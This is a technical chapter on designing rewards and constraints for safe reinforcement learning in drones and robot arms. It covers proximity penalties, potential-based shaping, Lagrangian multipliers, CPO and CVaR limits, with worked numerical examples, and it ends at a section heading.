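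In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026), a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal behind two pillars may have learned to crash deliberately. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy trained without a proximity penalty came to collide every time. Hao treats this as a failure to learn and does not call it deliberate. But the reward in the main experiments subtracts 0.05 plus the distance to the goal in metres at each step, so a step 20 cm from the goal loses 0.25, more than the collision penalty of 0.2. If the preliminary runs used the same weights, an arm that had not yet found the goal could lose fewer points by hitting a pillar at once. In the main experiments, Hao let the arm pass through the pillars and subtracted 0.2 for every step it spent inside them.

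### What a proximity penalty changes

Suppose the delivery drone also loses *w* points for every step in the gap. It spends an average of 5.85 steps there on a short flight, so the detour becomes the better route once *w* exceeds about 0.64, even with no crash penalty. The detour's return is still 33.58 because that route stays clear of the buildings. A crash penalty, by contrast, lowers the value of every flight that carries any risk. A proximity penalty makes the drone stay grounded only if the designer draws the penalty zone too wide. If the zone covered the whole detour, a penalty above 2.1 points per step would keep the drone on its pad.

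The effect on clearance is larger. If a drone is penalised for hitting a wall but not for flying close to it, passing at one centimetre earns the same reward as passing at a metre. The penalty per step then makes the shortest path score highest, and that path runs right along the wall.

Hao's main experiment measures this on the arm. The pillars had a radius of 3 cm during training, and the policy could not observe them, so it could learn about them only through the reward. The proximity penalty was

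$$\Phi = \left(\frac{0.08 - d}{0.08}\right)^2$$

for each pillar, where *d* is the horizontal clearance in metres. It is zero beyond 8 cm, a quarter at 4 cm and 1 at the surface, and Hao multiplied it by 1.5. After training, Hao made the pillars thicker, up to a radius of 5.5 cm, and counted how often the arm reached its goal without a collision.

| Reward | Average clearance | Safe arrivals, 3 cm pillars | Safe arrivals, 5.5 cm pillars |
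|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 plus proximity penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The four rewards gave nearly the same results with the original pillars, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference. Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 added almost nothing to the clearance. With a 50-fold increase, two of the ten training runs still succeeded at least half the time with the thickest pillars, compared with all 30 runs that used the proximity penalty. The extra clearance made the path about 19% longer. When Hao doubled the weight of the proximity penalty, three of ten runs never learned to reach the goal, much like the drone that stays on its pad.

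An arm that can pass through pillars with little penalty is very different from a drone flying among trees, and Hao acknowledges that the small penalty explains part of the steep decline. But the margin is thin because a crash penalty doesn't change with distance outside the obstacle, which is also true for drones.

Hao deliberately changed which policy is best. Potential-based shaping, which the next section covers, adds a reward equal to the discounted change in a function of the state and leaves the best policy unchanged.

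Speed is less straightforward. A crash penalty slows the drone only where speed makes a crash more likely. A proximity penalty charged per step is in effect a charge for time, so a drone that rushes past a wall in three steps pays half as much as one that takes six. *E2E-Fly* (2026), a training system for quadrotors, counters this by making the proximity penalty grow with the speed at which the drone approaches the nearest obstacle, so that it brakes in time. A separate, fixed penalty covers the crash itself. But a drone flying parallel to a wall is not approaching it and would pay nothing under this term, however close the wall is. (Making the cost of the *collision* depend on speed is a different idea, which comes up later with crashes that a vehicle can survive.)

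### Three weights on a quadrotor

In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues varied the weight of a proximity penalty on a simulated quadrotor. The drone flew at up to one metre per second towards a target in a room with four vertical cylinders, each 0.7 metres in radius. The penalty is close to 1 at a cylinder's surface and falls to about 0.37 at a clearance of 25 cm and 0.14 at 50 cm. Inside the cylinder it rises further but never exceeds 2. The team combined the penalties from each flight, emphasising the worst moments, and multiplied the result by a fixed weight.

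They trained these policies in a simulator that directly calculates how a small change in the policy would alter the total cost, rather than by ordinary trial and error. The experiment therefore shows which behavior different penalties encourage, separately from the problems of exploration. They tested every policy on the same 10,240 scenarios.

| Penalty weight | Flights that entered an obstacle | Flights that reached the target | Clearance that 95% of flights kept | Task cost |
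|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.23% | 100% | −66 cm | 0.34 |
| 16 | 8.66% | 67.9% | −4 cm | 6.76 |
| 32 | 0.29% | 19.4% | +8 cm | 12.05 |

Simulated cylinders do not stop a drone, so a drone that flies through one and reaches the target still counts as arriving. The cylinders have a radius of 70 cm, so a clearance of −66 cm means that some of these drones passed almost through the centre. At a weight of 32, four out of five drones failed to arrive within the 18 seconds allowed. The task cost, which combines rotation, jerky commands and departures from the desired velocity towards the target, rose 35-fold between the lowest weight and the highest.

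As in the delivery example, the drone flew straight through the hazard when the penalty was low and rarely reached its target when the penalty was high. At the middle weight it did poorly on both safety and arrivals, colliding on one flight in twelve and missing a third of its targets. A weight between the three tested might work better, but the results do not include one.

Tan and colleagues got much better results with fixed weights from an earlier penalty formula called B2N, which adds up collision penalties over the whole flight. A policy trained with it reached every target without a collision and kept 66 cm of clearance on 95% of flights, at a task cost of 1.70. When they trained B2N by ordinary reinforcement learning instead, 0.18% of flights entered an obstacle and 90.5% reached the target. So the poor trade-off in the table comes partly from the particular penalty used there, and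 the shape of the penalty curve can matter as much as its weight.

B2N lost its advantage in a denser room. With eight cylinders instead of four, and narrower gaps between them, the version that had reached every target reached only 58.3%. Tan and colleagues suggest that its fixed weights may need retuning for each new environment. Their own method, covered in a later section, adjusts the weight automatically during training to meet a cost limit, and it still reached 99% of the targets in the denser room.

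### Exploration noise moves the path as well

Two drones with identical rewards can learn different routes if their learning rules treat exploration differently. The standard illustration is the textbook exercise cliff walking. The learner moves through a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares between these corners are a cliff. Every move earns a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the learner back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, while a path along the top row takes 17. Under epsilon-greedy exploration with ε at 10%, the learner picks one of the four directions at random with 10% probability, so at each square on the edge it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off.

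The exercise compares two learning rules, *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*. Both keep an estimate *Q* of the return that follows each action in each square. After a move that earns reward *r* and leads to a new square *s′*, both shift the estimate for that move towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \max_{a} Q(s', a) \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + Q(s', a')$$

Here *a′* is the action the learner takes next, even if that action is random. The Q-learning target uses only the best next action, so its estimates ignore the chance of a random step off the edge. Q-learning therefore finds the path along the edge, which is the best path for a learner that makes no random moves. Because this learner makes random moves, about a quarter of its attempts end in a fall.

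Sarsa's value estimates include the effects of random steps in proportion to how often they happen. Walking past ten cliff squares at a 2.5% risk each loses an average of about 25 points in falls, while the longer path loses only four extra points, so Sarsa learns to go round through the upper part of the grid. During training it scores about −25 per episode, compared with about −50 for Q-learning, even though Q-learning has found the shorter path. If the share of random moves gradually falls to zero, both learn to take the path along the cliff edge.

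The same thing can happen to the delivery drone. Suppose that exploration noise doubles the risk in the gap from 1% to 2% per step and leaves the detour unaffected. The penalty at which the detour becomes the better route then drops from 77 to about 12. With *C* = 50, a drone that learns by Sarsa takes the detour during training, while one that learns by Q-learning flies for the gap and crashes on 11% of those flights. Once the engineers switch the noise off, the route through the gap is better at this penalty. Sarsa's caution is still useful for a real vehicle that has to survive its training, because Sarsa accounts for the risk of the training flights, while Q-learning accounts for the risk of the finished policy.

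The difference concerns only the learner's own randomness. Gusts belong to the environment, and both rules take them into account.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a collection of small test environments for safety problems, includes an extreme case. An agent on its way to a goal worth 50 points can drink a flask of whisky for 5 more, after which 90% of its moves are random. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it evaluates the best policy rather than the one the agent is following, so it rates the drunk agent as if the agent could still walk straight to the goal. Sarsa, which is *on-policy*, takes the random moves into account and can learn that drinking leads to poor results.

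### The first crash still has to happen

In ordinary trial-and-error learning, none of these penalties has any effect until the drone incurs it. A drone with a crash penalty of a million makes the same flights as one with a penalty of zero until it hits something. Until then, every short flight through the gap has earned 40 points and every detour 34, so the drone's experience favors the gap.

Rare crashes take a long time to show up. By the calculation used earlier for return rates, an event with a 1% probability needs 299 trials for a 95% chance of happening at least once. After 100 detours, there is still a 37% chance that none has ended in a crash. Crashes on the short route show up sooner, with a 95% chance of at least one in 50 flights. Trying each route 100 times to get a rough idea of which is safer would destroy about seven drones on average.

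A larger penalty makes the estimates less reliable too. At *C* = 3,000 the detour is worth 3.58 points on average, but individual flights earn either +34 or about −3,000, so the average of a small sample depends almost entirely on whether it includes a crash. The drone would need to fly about 7,100 detours, and would crash on about 71 of them, to bring the standard error down to 3.58, the size of the average return. Tan and colleagues can accept collisions during training because they train entirely in simulation.

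Proximity penalties are a partial solution, because the drone is penalized from its first pass through the gap, whether or not it crashes. Hao tested the arm's policies every 15,000 training steps. With the proximity penalty, the median run was free of collisions from the first test onwards, while without it the median run took 127,500 steps to reach that point. The tests did not count collisions during exploration, so the results show faster learning but not that early training was safe.

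A proximity penalty requires someone to identify the hazard and something to measure the distance to it. Hao's simulator computed the penalty from the exact positions of the pillars. In one of the test environments by Leike and colleagues, a robot breaks if it enters water. It receives its distance to the nearest water at every step and has to keep that distance above zero, even while learning. On a real drone, the measurement has to come from sensors or a map. Su and Zhu use a depth camera and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Their penalty would not help with a wire too thin for either sensor to detect.

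A sensor alone is not enough either. When Hao gave the arm the positions of the pillars but no proximity penalty, it still collided in 13.5% of episodes at the training size, no better than without the positions. A proximity penalty also can't cover hazards that don't depend on distance, such as mechanical failure. The police drone in West Bridgford was far from any obstacle when its motor arm folded.

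## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Hao's proximity penalty gave the arm more clearance because it changed which path was best. A designer may instead want to keep the best policy under the existing reward and only help the drone find it with fewer crashes. Adding rewards to guide learning is called *reward shaping*, and it can easily go wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner on a bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides). It earned a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

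Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a number, high for promising states and low for bad ones. Moving from state *s* to state *s′* then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal, riding a metre away loses about as much as riding a metre closer earns. Ng and his co-authors also proved that this is the only safe form when the designer knows nothing about the environment. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other addition can make a worse policy score best in some MDP.

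### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose that a flight passes through the states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_N. With discounting, its extra rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope. If the flight goes on for ever, γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed bounds, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero. That leaves

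$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

where G is the original return and G′ the shaped one. The drone's actions have no influence on where it starts, so every policy's return from that start shifts by the same constant. The best policy stays the best, and the ranking of all the others stays the same too. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this holds whatever the transition probabilities are, so the designer does not need a model of the wind or the motors.

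### A charge on approach and a refund on departure

Let Φ be 0 at three metres or more from a wall, −2 at two metres and −6 at one metre. The drone flies to one metre from the wall and back out, moving one metre per step. A γ of 0.9 is lower than a flight controller would use, but it makes the effect of discounting easy to see.

| Move | Extra reward | Value discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
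| 3 m to 2 m | −1.8 | −1.80 |
| 2 m to 1 m | −3.4 | −3.06 |
| 1 m to 2 m | +4.2 | +3.40 |
| 2 m to 3 m | +2.0 | +1.46 |
| Whole trip | | 0.00 |

The drone loses points as it approaches and regains all of them as it leaves. A proximity penalty of 2 points at two metres and 6 points at one metre would deduct about 9 points over the same trip and return none of them.

If the drone hovers at one metre instead of leaving, it earns 0.9 × (−6) + 6 = +0.6 at every step. These rewards gradually return the penalty it received for approaching the wall. With discounting, hovering there forever is worth 6 points, the same as flying straight out, so the shaping does not favour loitering beside the wall. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. Individual moves around a loop can earn something, but no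 policy can raise its total return by looping.

These small rewards can still mislead an agent early in training. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that when a potential is negative, a small enough move towards a worse state earns a positive reward. Here, moving closer until the potential drops from −6 to −6.5 earns 0.15. The effect shrinks as γ approaches 1.

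### Fewer crashes early, the same caution at the end

In the delivery example with a crash penalty of 50, the best policy is to fly through the gap, which causes 59 crashes per thousand orders. Suppose the designer sets the potential to −20 inside the gap and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting. The drone now loses 20 points when it enters the gap, whether or not it crashes. A learner that updates its estimates after every step will rate the gap poorly after a single visit and mostly take the detour. Diverting a hundred flights this way saves about five drones.

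The drone also gets the 20 points back whenever it leaves the gap. As it keeps exploring, its estimate for entering the gap gradually comes to include these returned points. Once the estimates are accurate, the gap is the best route again and the drone crashes 59 times per thousand orders, however low the designer sets the potential. A plain proximity penalty of more than about 0.23 points per step in the gap would make the detour permanently better.

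Shaping is therefore most useful when the original reward already favors the safe route. With a crash penalty of 100, the detour is already the best policy, and the potential can help the drone settle on it after fewer crashes. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a cart balancing a pole. If the only penalty is for letting the pole fall, all other states look equally good until the effect of a fall has spread back through the value estimates. A potential that drops as the pole tilts provides earlier evidence that tilting is bad. A similar potential could provide this evidence to a quadrotor before it tilts too far to recover.

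A poorly chosen potential can cause crashes. If a drone's potential is minus its straight-line distance from its destination, the drone earns extra reward for flying toward any building in the way. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) stresses that an unchanged best policy does not mean that the learner avoids dangerous states during training. It also cites maze experiments by Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) in which a reward based on the shortest path worked better than one based on simple distance.

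### Crashes and time-outs

Real flights end, so the term γ^N Φ(s_N) does not vanish. It depends on the final state, which the policy influences. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first state gives 100 + 10γ and entering the second gives 1,000γ, so the learner is trained to enter the second whenever γ is above about 0.1.

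The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a crash. In the wall example, a drone that hits the wall from one metre away then gets its 6 points back on impact. If it didn't, shaping would change the total penalty for a crash. The original crash penalty still applies in full.

A designer who instead gives the crash a very low potential is in effect raising the crash penalty. In the delivery example, a crash penalty of 50 and a crash potential of −30 together act as a penalty of 80. That is just above the threshold of 77, so the detour becomes the best route and the drone becomes more cautious.

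The error can also favor crashing. Suppose the potential measures progress, with −40 at the depot and −2 beside the garden, and the designer forgets to set it to zero at the end of an episode. The shaping then wrongly gives crashing beside the garden 38 more points than sitting on the depot pad until the time-out, which offsets most of a 50-point crash penalty.

Time limits cause the same problem. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that practical algorithms stop after a finite number of steps, so the shaped return depends on the last state reached. After 250 steps, about 8% of the final potential remains in the return if γ is 0.99, but 78% if γ is 0.999. Grześ's remedy works here too. A state's potential has to be zero only for the flight that stops there, so other flights can pass through the state with its usual potential.

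When the only reward is for reaching a goal, setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode gives all failed episodes the same return, however close they came to the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero final potentials and accepts that shaping may change the best policy.

### Stopping before the estimates settle

The theorem compares the returns of policies but does not predict which policy a learner will have after limited training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state *s*. Given the same experiences, both make identical updates, and under epsilon-greedy exploration they choose each action with the same probability. The potential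 therefore has the same effect as a change to the starting estimates, which experience gradually corrects.

The shaping potential keeps much of its influence in states that the drone rarely visits. If engineers stop training early, the drone may still avoid a wall because the potential is low near it, which would make the drone more cautious than the original reward justifies. More training could remove that caution, and an unfinished policy is not guaranteed to err on the safe side.

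Even an ideal potential does not ensure fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used the true value of every state as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid, so the best actions received a shaped reward of zero and all others received less. When the learner's initial estimates were all −1 or all +1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With initial estimates of 0.01, it learned quickly because a best action stood out as soon as the learner tried it.

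Results from other systems are mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed on a humanoid robot, although the potential-based terms were easier to tune because their scale mattered less. *RECREG* (2026), which trains a separate policy for safety, tested an automatically generated potential. The potential made learning slightly unstable in one algorithm, which settled on a suboptimal policy. In another, learning collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. A drone could therefore learn not to fly even though shaping had left the best policy unchanged.

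### Shaping and filtering on a simulated drone

Naeem and Haque (2026), in *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, combined shaping with a filter that corrects the drone's commands after training. They tested it only in simulation, modelling the drone as a sphere at constant altitude. The policy adjusts speed and heading and detects obstacles with nine distance measurements across a 120-degree arc ahead. The basic reward covers arrival, collisions and speed. They added three potentials to it: one rises as the drone gets closer to its target, one as it turns towards the target, and one as the free space in front of it increases.

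Naeem and Haque leave γ out of the shaping formula because it is almost 1. Parr mentions that people sometimes do this, but *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states that the formula must use the learner's own discount factor. Without γ, the drone in the earlier example loses 0.90 points on the round trip to the wall instead of zero, exactly a tenth of what it loses under the proximity penalty. The omission adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ for every state the drone passes through, so Naeem and Haque's drone has a slight but lasting preference for open space. Their formulas also make no exception for the last step of a flight, so the theorem does not strictly apply to their policy.

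They trained it for a million steps in an area of 1,000 × 1,000 units with 20 fixed and 5 moving obstacles, then tested it on 1,000 flights in the same setting. Compared with a hand-designed reward from an earlier project, the new reward cut the average flight by 19%, from 329 steps to 267. The success rate rose from 95.6% to 96.2%, a difference of six flights that could easily be due to chance. Naeem and Haque did not test the basic reward without shaping, so the results don't show how much shaping contributed to the shorter flights. Randomizing the obstacle positions in each training episode had a larger effect. A policy trained without this randomization succeeded on only 774 of the 1,000 flights and took 397 steps on average.

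The training figures do not show that shaping prevented crashes. The drone failed on 8.4% of its training flights with the new reward and 8.9% with the old one, counting all failures and not only collisions. If these averages cover the whole run, the drone failed on about 310 flights in the million steps with the new reward and about 265 with the old one, because flights were shorter with the new reward and more of them fit into the same number of steps.

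To test the filter, Naeem and Haque put the trained policy, without retraining it, into a much more crowded area of 100 × 100 units with 40 fixed and 10 moving obstacles. The filter replaces each velocity command with the closest one that meets the conditions set by a *control Lyapunov function*, which requires progress towards the target, and by *control barrier functions*, which keep the drone away from obstacles and inside the area. Each row below covers 100 flights towards a fixed target.

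| Controller | Arrivals | Collisions | Left the area | Timed out | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, 1 decision per second | 44 | 2 | 51 | 3 | 102.8 |
| Policy, 10 decisions per second | 73 | 4 | 22 | 1 | 75.0 |
| Policy with Lyapunov condition | 75 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 52.9 |
| Policy with both conditions | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 59.5 |

More frequent decisions kept more flights inside the area. The Lyapunov condition made flights faster and kept the drone inside the area on almost every flight, but it also pulled the drone into obstacles on its way to the target. The barrier functions removed nearly all of these collisions and added about seven steps per flight. With a moving target, collisions rose from 3 to 38 when Naeem and Haque added the Lyapunov condition, then fell to 2 when they added the barrier functions. When they removed the filter's speed limit, all 100 flights reached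 the target in both settings.

Every row used the same shaped policy, so the filter tests do not show whether shaping helped. Naeem and Haque added the filter only after training, so it could not have prevented any of the failed flights during learning.

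## Setting a limit on crashes instead of a price

A designer who sets a crash penalty finds out only after training how often the drone crashes. In the delivery example, every penalty between about 77 and 3,360 gave ten crashes per thousand orders, and the designer could not have known this without first working out each route's risk. The designer can instead choose a tolerable crash rate and let the learning algorithm find the penalty that produces it.

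OpenAI's 2019 blog post *Safety Gym* explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving may earn the most. The designer can instead set a limit on the collision rate, and training then raises the fine until the car stays within that limit.

### The constrained Markov decision process

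A *constrained MDP* is an ordinary MDP that also keeps a running total of harm, called the *cost*, separate from the reward. The learner has to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where J_r is the expected return, J_c the expected total cost of a flight, and *d* the cost limit. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the flight, and nothing else has a cost. The expected cost is then the probability of a crash, and *d* = 0.02 allows a crash on 2% of flights.

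This interpretation requires an undiscounted cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) discounts the cost in the same way as the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98 at 50 commands a second. With those settings, a crash five seconds ahead would count as 0.6% of an immediate crash, and the limit would hardly restrict it.

These are the best policies for the delivery drone under different limits:

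| Limit *d* | Best policy | Crashes per 1,000 orders | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Short route | 59 | 37.3 |
| 2% | Short route on 21% of orders, detour on the rest | 20 | 34.4 |
| 1% | Detour | 10 | 33.6 |
| 0.5% | Detour on half the orders, otherwise stay on the pad | 5 | 16.8 |
| 0 | Stay on the pad | 0 | 0 |

At a limit of 2%, the drone crashes as often as the limit allows. It flies through the gap on a fifth of its orders to save six steps, although a penalty of 100 would have kept it on the detour and halved the crashes. The constrained problem gives no reward for crashing less often than the limit allows. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, treats this as natural, because beyond some point, reducing the constrained quantity further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. That is hard to accept for crashes, since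 the tenth lost drone costs as much as the twentieth. A designer can avoid the problem by keeping a realistic crash penalty in the reward and adding the limit to it.

Ray and colleagues add that a fixed penalty does not require safety during training, even if it leads to a safe final policy. They also expect a cost function to transfer better between tasks than a reward. A cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is doing. An operator could likewise use the same crash limit for deliveries and roof inspections, but would have to retune a penalty whenever the rewards changed.

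They also reject the demand that every mistake be reversible, which Moldovan and Abbeel's definition builds on, because it rules out good irreversible actions, such as handing over a parcel, as well as bad ones. But a cost limit still requires a correct definition of harm. If only crashes count toward the limit, the drone may still fly just above people's heads.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

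The *Lagrangian method* turns the constrained problem back into an ordinary one with a penalty. It combines reward and cost in a single score,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where the *multiplier* λ is never negative. While λ stays fixed, the term λ*d* is the same for every policy, so λ works exactly like the crash penalty *C*. Training repeats three steps:

1. The drone flies a batch of episodes, and the algorithm records rewards and crashes.
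2. The algorithm changes the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. It raises λ if the crash rate was above the limit and lowers λ if the rate was below it: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose the limit is 2% and λ moves by 15 points for every percentage point between the crash rate and the limit. To simplify the arithmetic, also assume that each policy update finds the best route for the current λ and that the algorithm then measures the new policy's crash rate exactly.

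| Round | λ | Best route | Crash rate | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short | 5.85% | +57.8 |
| 2 | 57.8 | Short | 5.85% | +57.8 |
| 3 | 115.6 | Detour | 1% | −15 |
| 4 | 100.6 | Detour | 1% | −15 |
| 5 | 85.6 | Detour | 1% | −15 |
| 6 | 70.6 | Short | 5.85% | +57.8 |
| 7 | 128.3 | Detour | 1% | −15 |

The drone changes route whenever λ crosses the threshold of 77 from the earlier section. Over many rounds it takes the short route about 21% of the time, so its average crash rate approaches the 2% limit, but no single round has that rate. Real algorithms change the policy only slightly at each update, so the swings are gentler. Even so, Tan and colleagues list overshoot and oscillation as known weaknesses of the method. One remedy, PID-Lagrangian, treats the violation as the error in a PID controller, whereas the plain update uses only the accumulated error.

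Random variation in the number of crashes adds to the swings. If a round has 100 flights, a policy with a true crash rate of 2% has no crashes in 13% of rounds. In those rounds, the multiplier falls by 30 points even though the policy is no safer. With a limit of one crash in 100,000 flights, almost every round would lower the multiplier, and the drone would become steadily less cautious until it crashed.

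*Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) applies the Lagrangian method to drones and adds a second neural network that estimates the future collision cost from each state. Tan and colleagues used an adjustable multiplier in the four-cylinder room where their fixed weights had worked poorly. The resulting policy reached every target and entered an obstacle on 0.44% of flights. Its task cost was 31% lower than that of B2N, the best fixed-penalty policy, but it flew much closer to the cylinders.

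The multiplier in that experiment started at 8 and settled at 2.29. Even with a larger fixed weight of 4, 99% of flights had entered an obstacle, so a designer could not have obtained the same policy by fixing the penalty at 2.29 from the start. A likely reason is that early training affects what a neural network learns later. The policy may have learned to go around the cylinders while the multiplier was high and continued to do so after it fell.

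The shape of the cost function also affects how the multiplier changes. When Tan and colleagues used B2N's collision cost with an adjustable multiplier, the multiplier kept growing throughout training because flying deep into an obstacle raised it sharply, while a safe flight barely lowered it. Their own cost has an upper bound, which keeps the increases and decreases similar in size.

### Predicting the cost before each update

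The Lagrangian method raises the multiplier only after the drone has exceeded the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, predicts the cost of a new policy before the drone flies it. The prediction uses data from the current policy π_k, so it is reliable only for similar policies. CPO therefore searches a small *trust region* around the current policy:

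$$\begin{aligned}
\max_\pi \;& E\big[A(s,a)\big] \\
\text{subject to}\;& J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,E\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d \\
& D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta
\end{aligned}$$

The *advantage* A is how much more return an action gives than the current policy's average choice in the same state, and A_c is the same comparison for cost. Both averages use the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take there. D_KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and δ sets the size of the trust region.

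Suppose the limit is crashes on 2% of flights. If the drone now crashes on 1.5%, CPO accepts only policy changes that it predicts will raise the crash rate by at most half a percentage point. If the drone crashes on 4% and no policy in the trust region has a predicted rate below 2%, CPO ignores the reward for that update and reduces the crash rate as fast as it can. CPO also calculates a new multiplier for every update instead of adjusting the previous one.

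Achiam and colleagues prove that if CPO solves this problem exactly, the next policy's cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε_c is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. For crash rates, this guarantee can be empty. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_c = 0.01, the permitted excess is 14, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Reducing the excess to one percentage point would require a δ of about five billionths. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the strictly guaranteed version of their update takes steps too small to be practical. They compensate for CPO's approximations by adding a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of whether the robot will soon enter an unsafe state.

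The CPO experiments used simulated ground robots. In one task, the robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often over- or undercorrected. A four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly met the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost began rising faster than the multiplier. A drone's cost could rise in the same way when it first learns to fly fast.

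Starting the multiplier at a high value of 1,000 kept a simple point robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalties did worse on the four-legged robot, which ran up very high safety costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

### Equal averages, unequal accidents

When every crash costs 1, a limit on expected cost and a limit on the probability of a crash are the same thing. They differ once some accidents are worse than others. Suppose a drone can take one of two routes:

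- On the hedge route, it damages a propeller on 10% of flights, and each repair costs $200.
- On the car-park route, it falls onto a parked car on one flight in 1,000, which costs $20,000.

Both routes cost $20 per flight on average. Ray and colleagues describe two alternatives to limiting this average. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the cost reaches some threshold. A constraint on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) limits the average cost of the worst fraction α of flights.

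| Limit | Hedge route | Car-park route |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most $20 | $20: allowed | $20: allowed |
| At most a 0.05% chance of a cost of $1,000 or more | 0%: allowed | 0.1%: forbidden |
| At most a 1% chance of any damage | 10%: forbidden | 0.1%: allowed |
| Average cost of at most $500 in the worst 1% of flights | $200: allowed | $2,000: forbidden |

The worst 1% of 1,000 car-park flights is ten flights. One costs $20,000 and the other nine cost nothing, so the average is $2,000. If the accident cost $2 million, this average would rise to $200,000, but the probabilities in the chance constraints would not change. The choice of α also matters. Over the worst 10% of flights, both routes have an average cost of $200, so the CVaR limit would allow both or neither.

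*TRC* (2023) combines a CVaR limit with trust-region updates. But no update rule can correct for accidents missing from the data. The car-park drone has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 flights without an accident, in which case its estimated CVaR would be zero.

Designers can also limit proximity instead of damage. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a Crazyflie to stay at least 10 cm from obstacles and from the edge of its arena. How an algorithm combines the readings from a whole flight then matters. Tan and colleagues tested CGPO, which limits the sum of a measure of proximity over the flight. With a limit of 5, the drone reached only 10.3% of its targets. With a limit of 40, it reached 97.7%, but 92.75% of its flights entered an obstacle.

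The sum works poorly because a long flight at a moderate distance can produce as high a sum as a brief collision. In a random pair of flights, one with a collision and one without, the collision flight has the higher sum only about 70% of the time. Tan and colleagues' measure, which gives most weight to the worst moments, ranks such pairs correctly 99.8% of the time.

A limit on total cost can also lead to the deliberate crashes described earlier. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that agents might learn to end an episode early, which keeps the total low. If time near obstacles has a cost but crashing does not, a drone could meet its limit by crashing soon after take-off.

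### Vehicles lost before the limit holds

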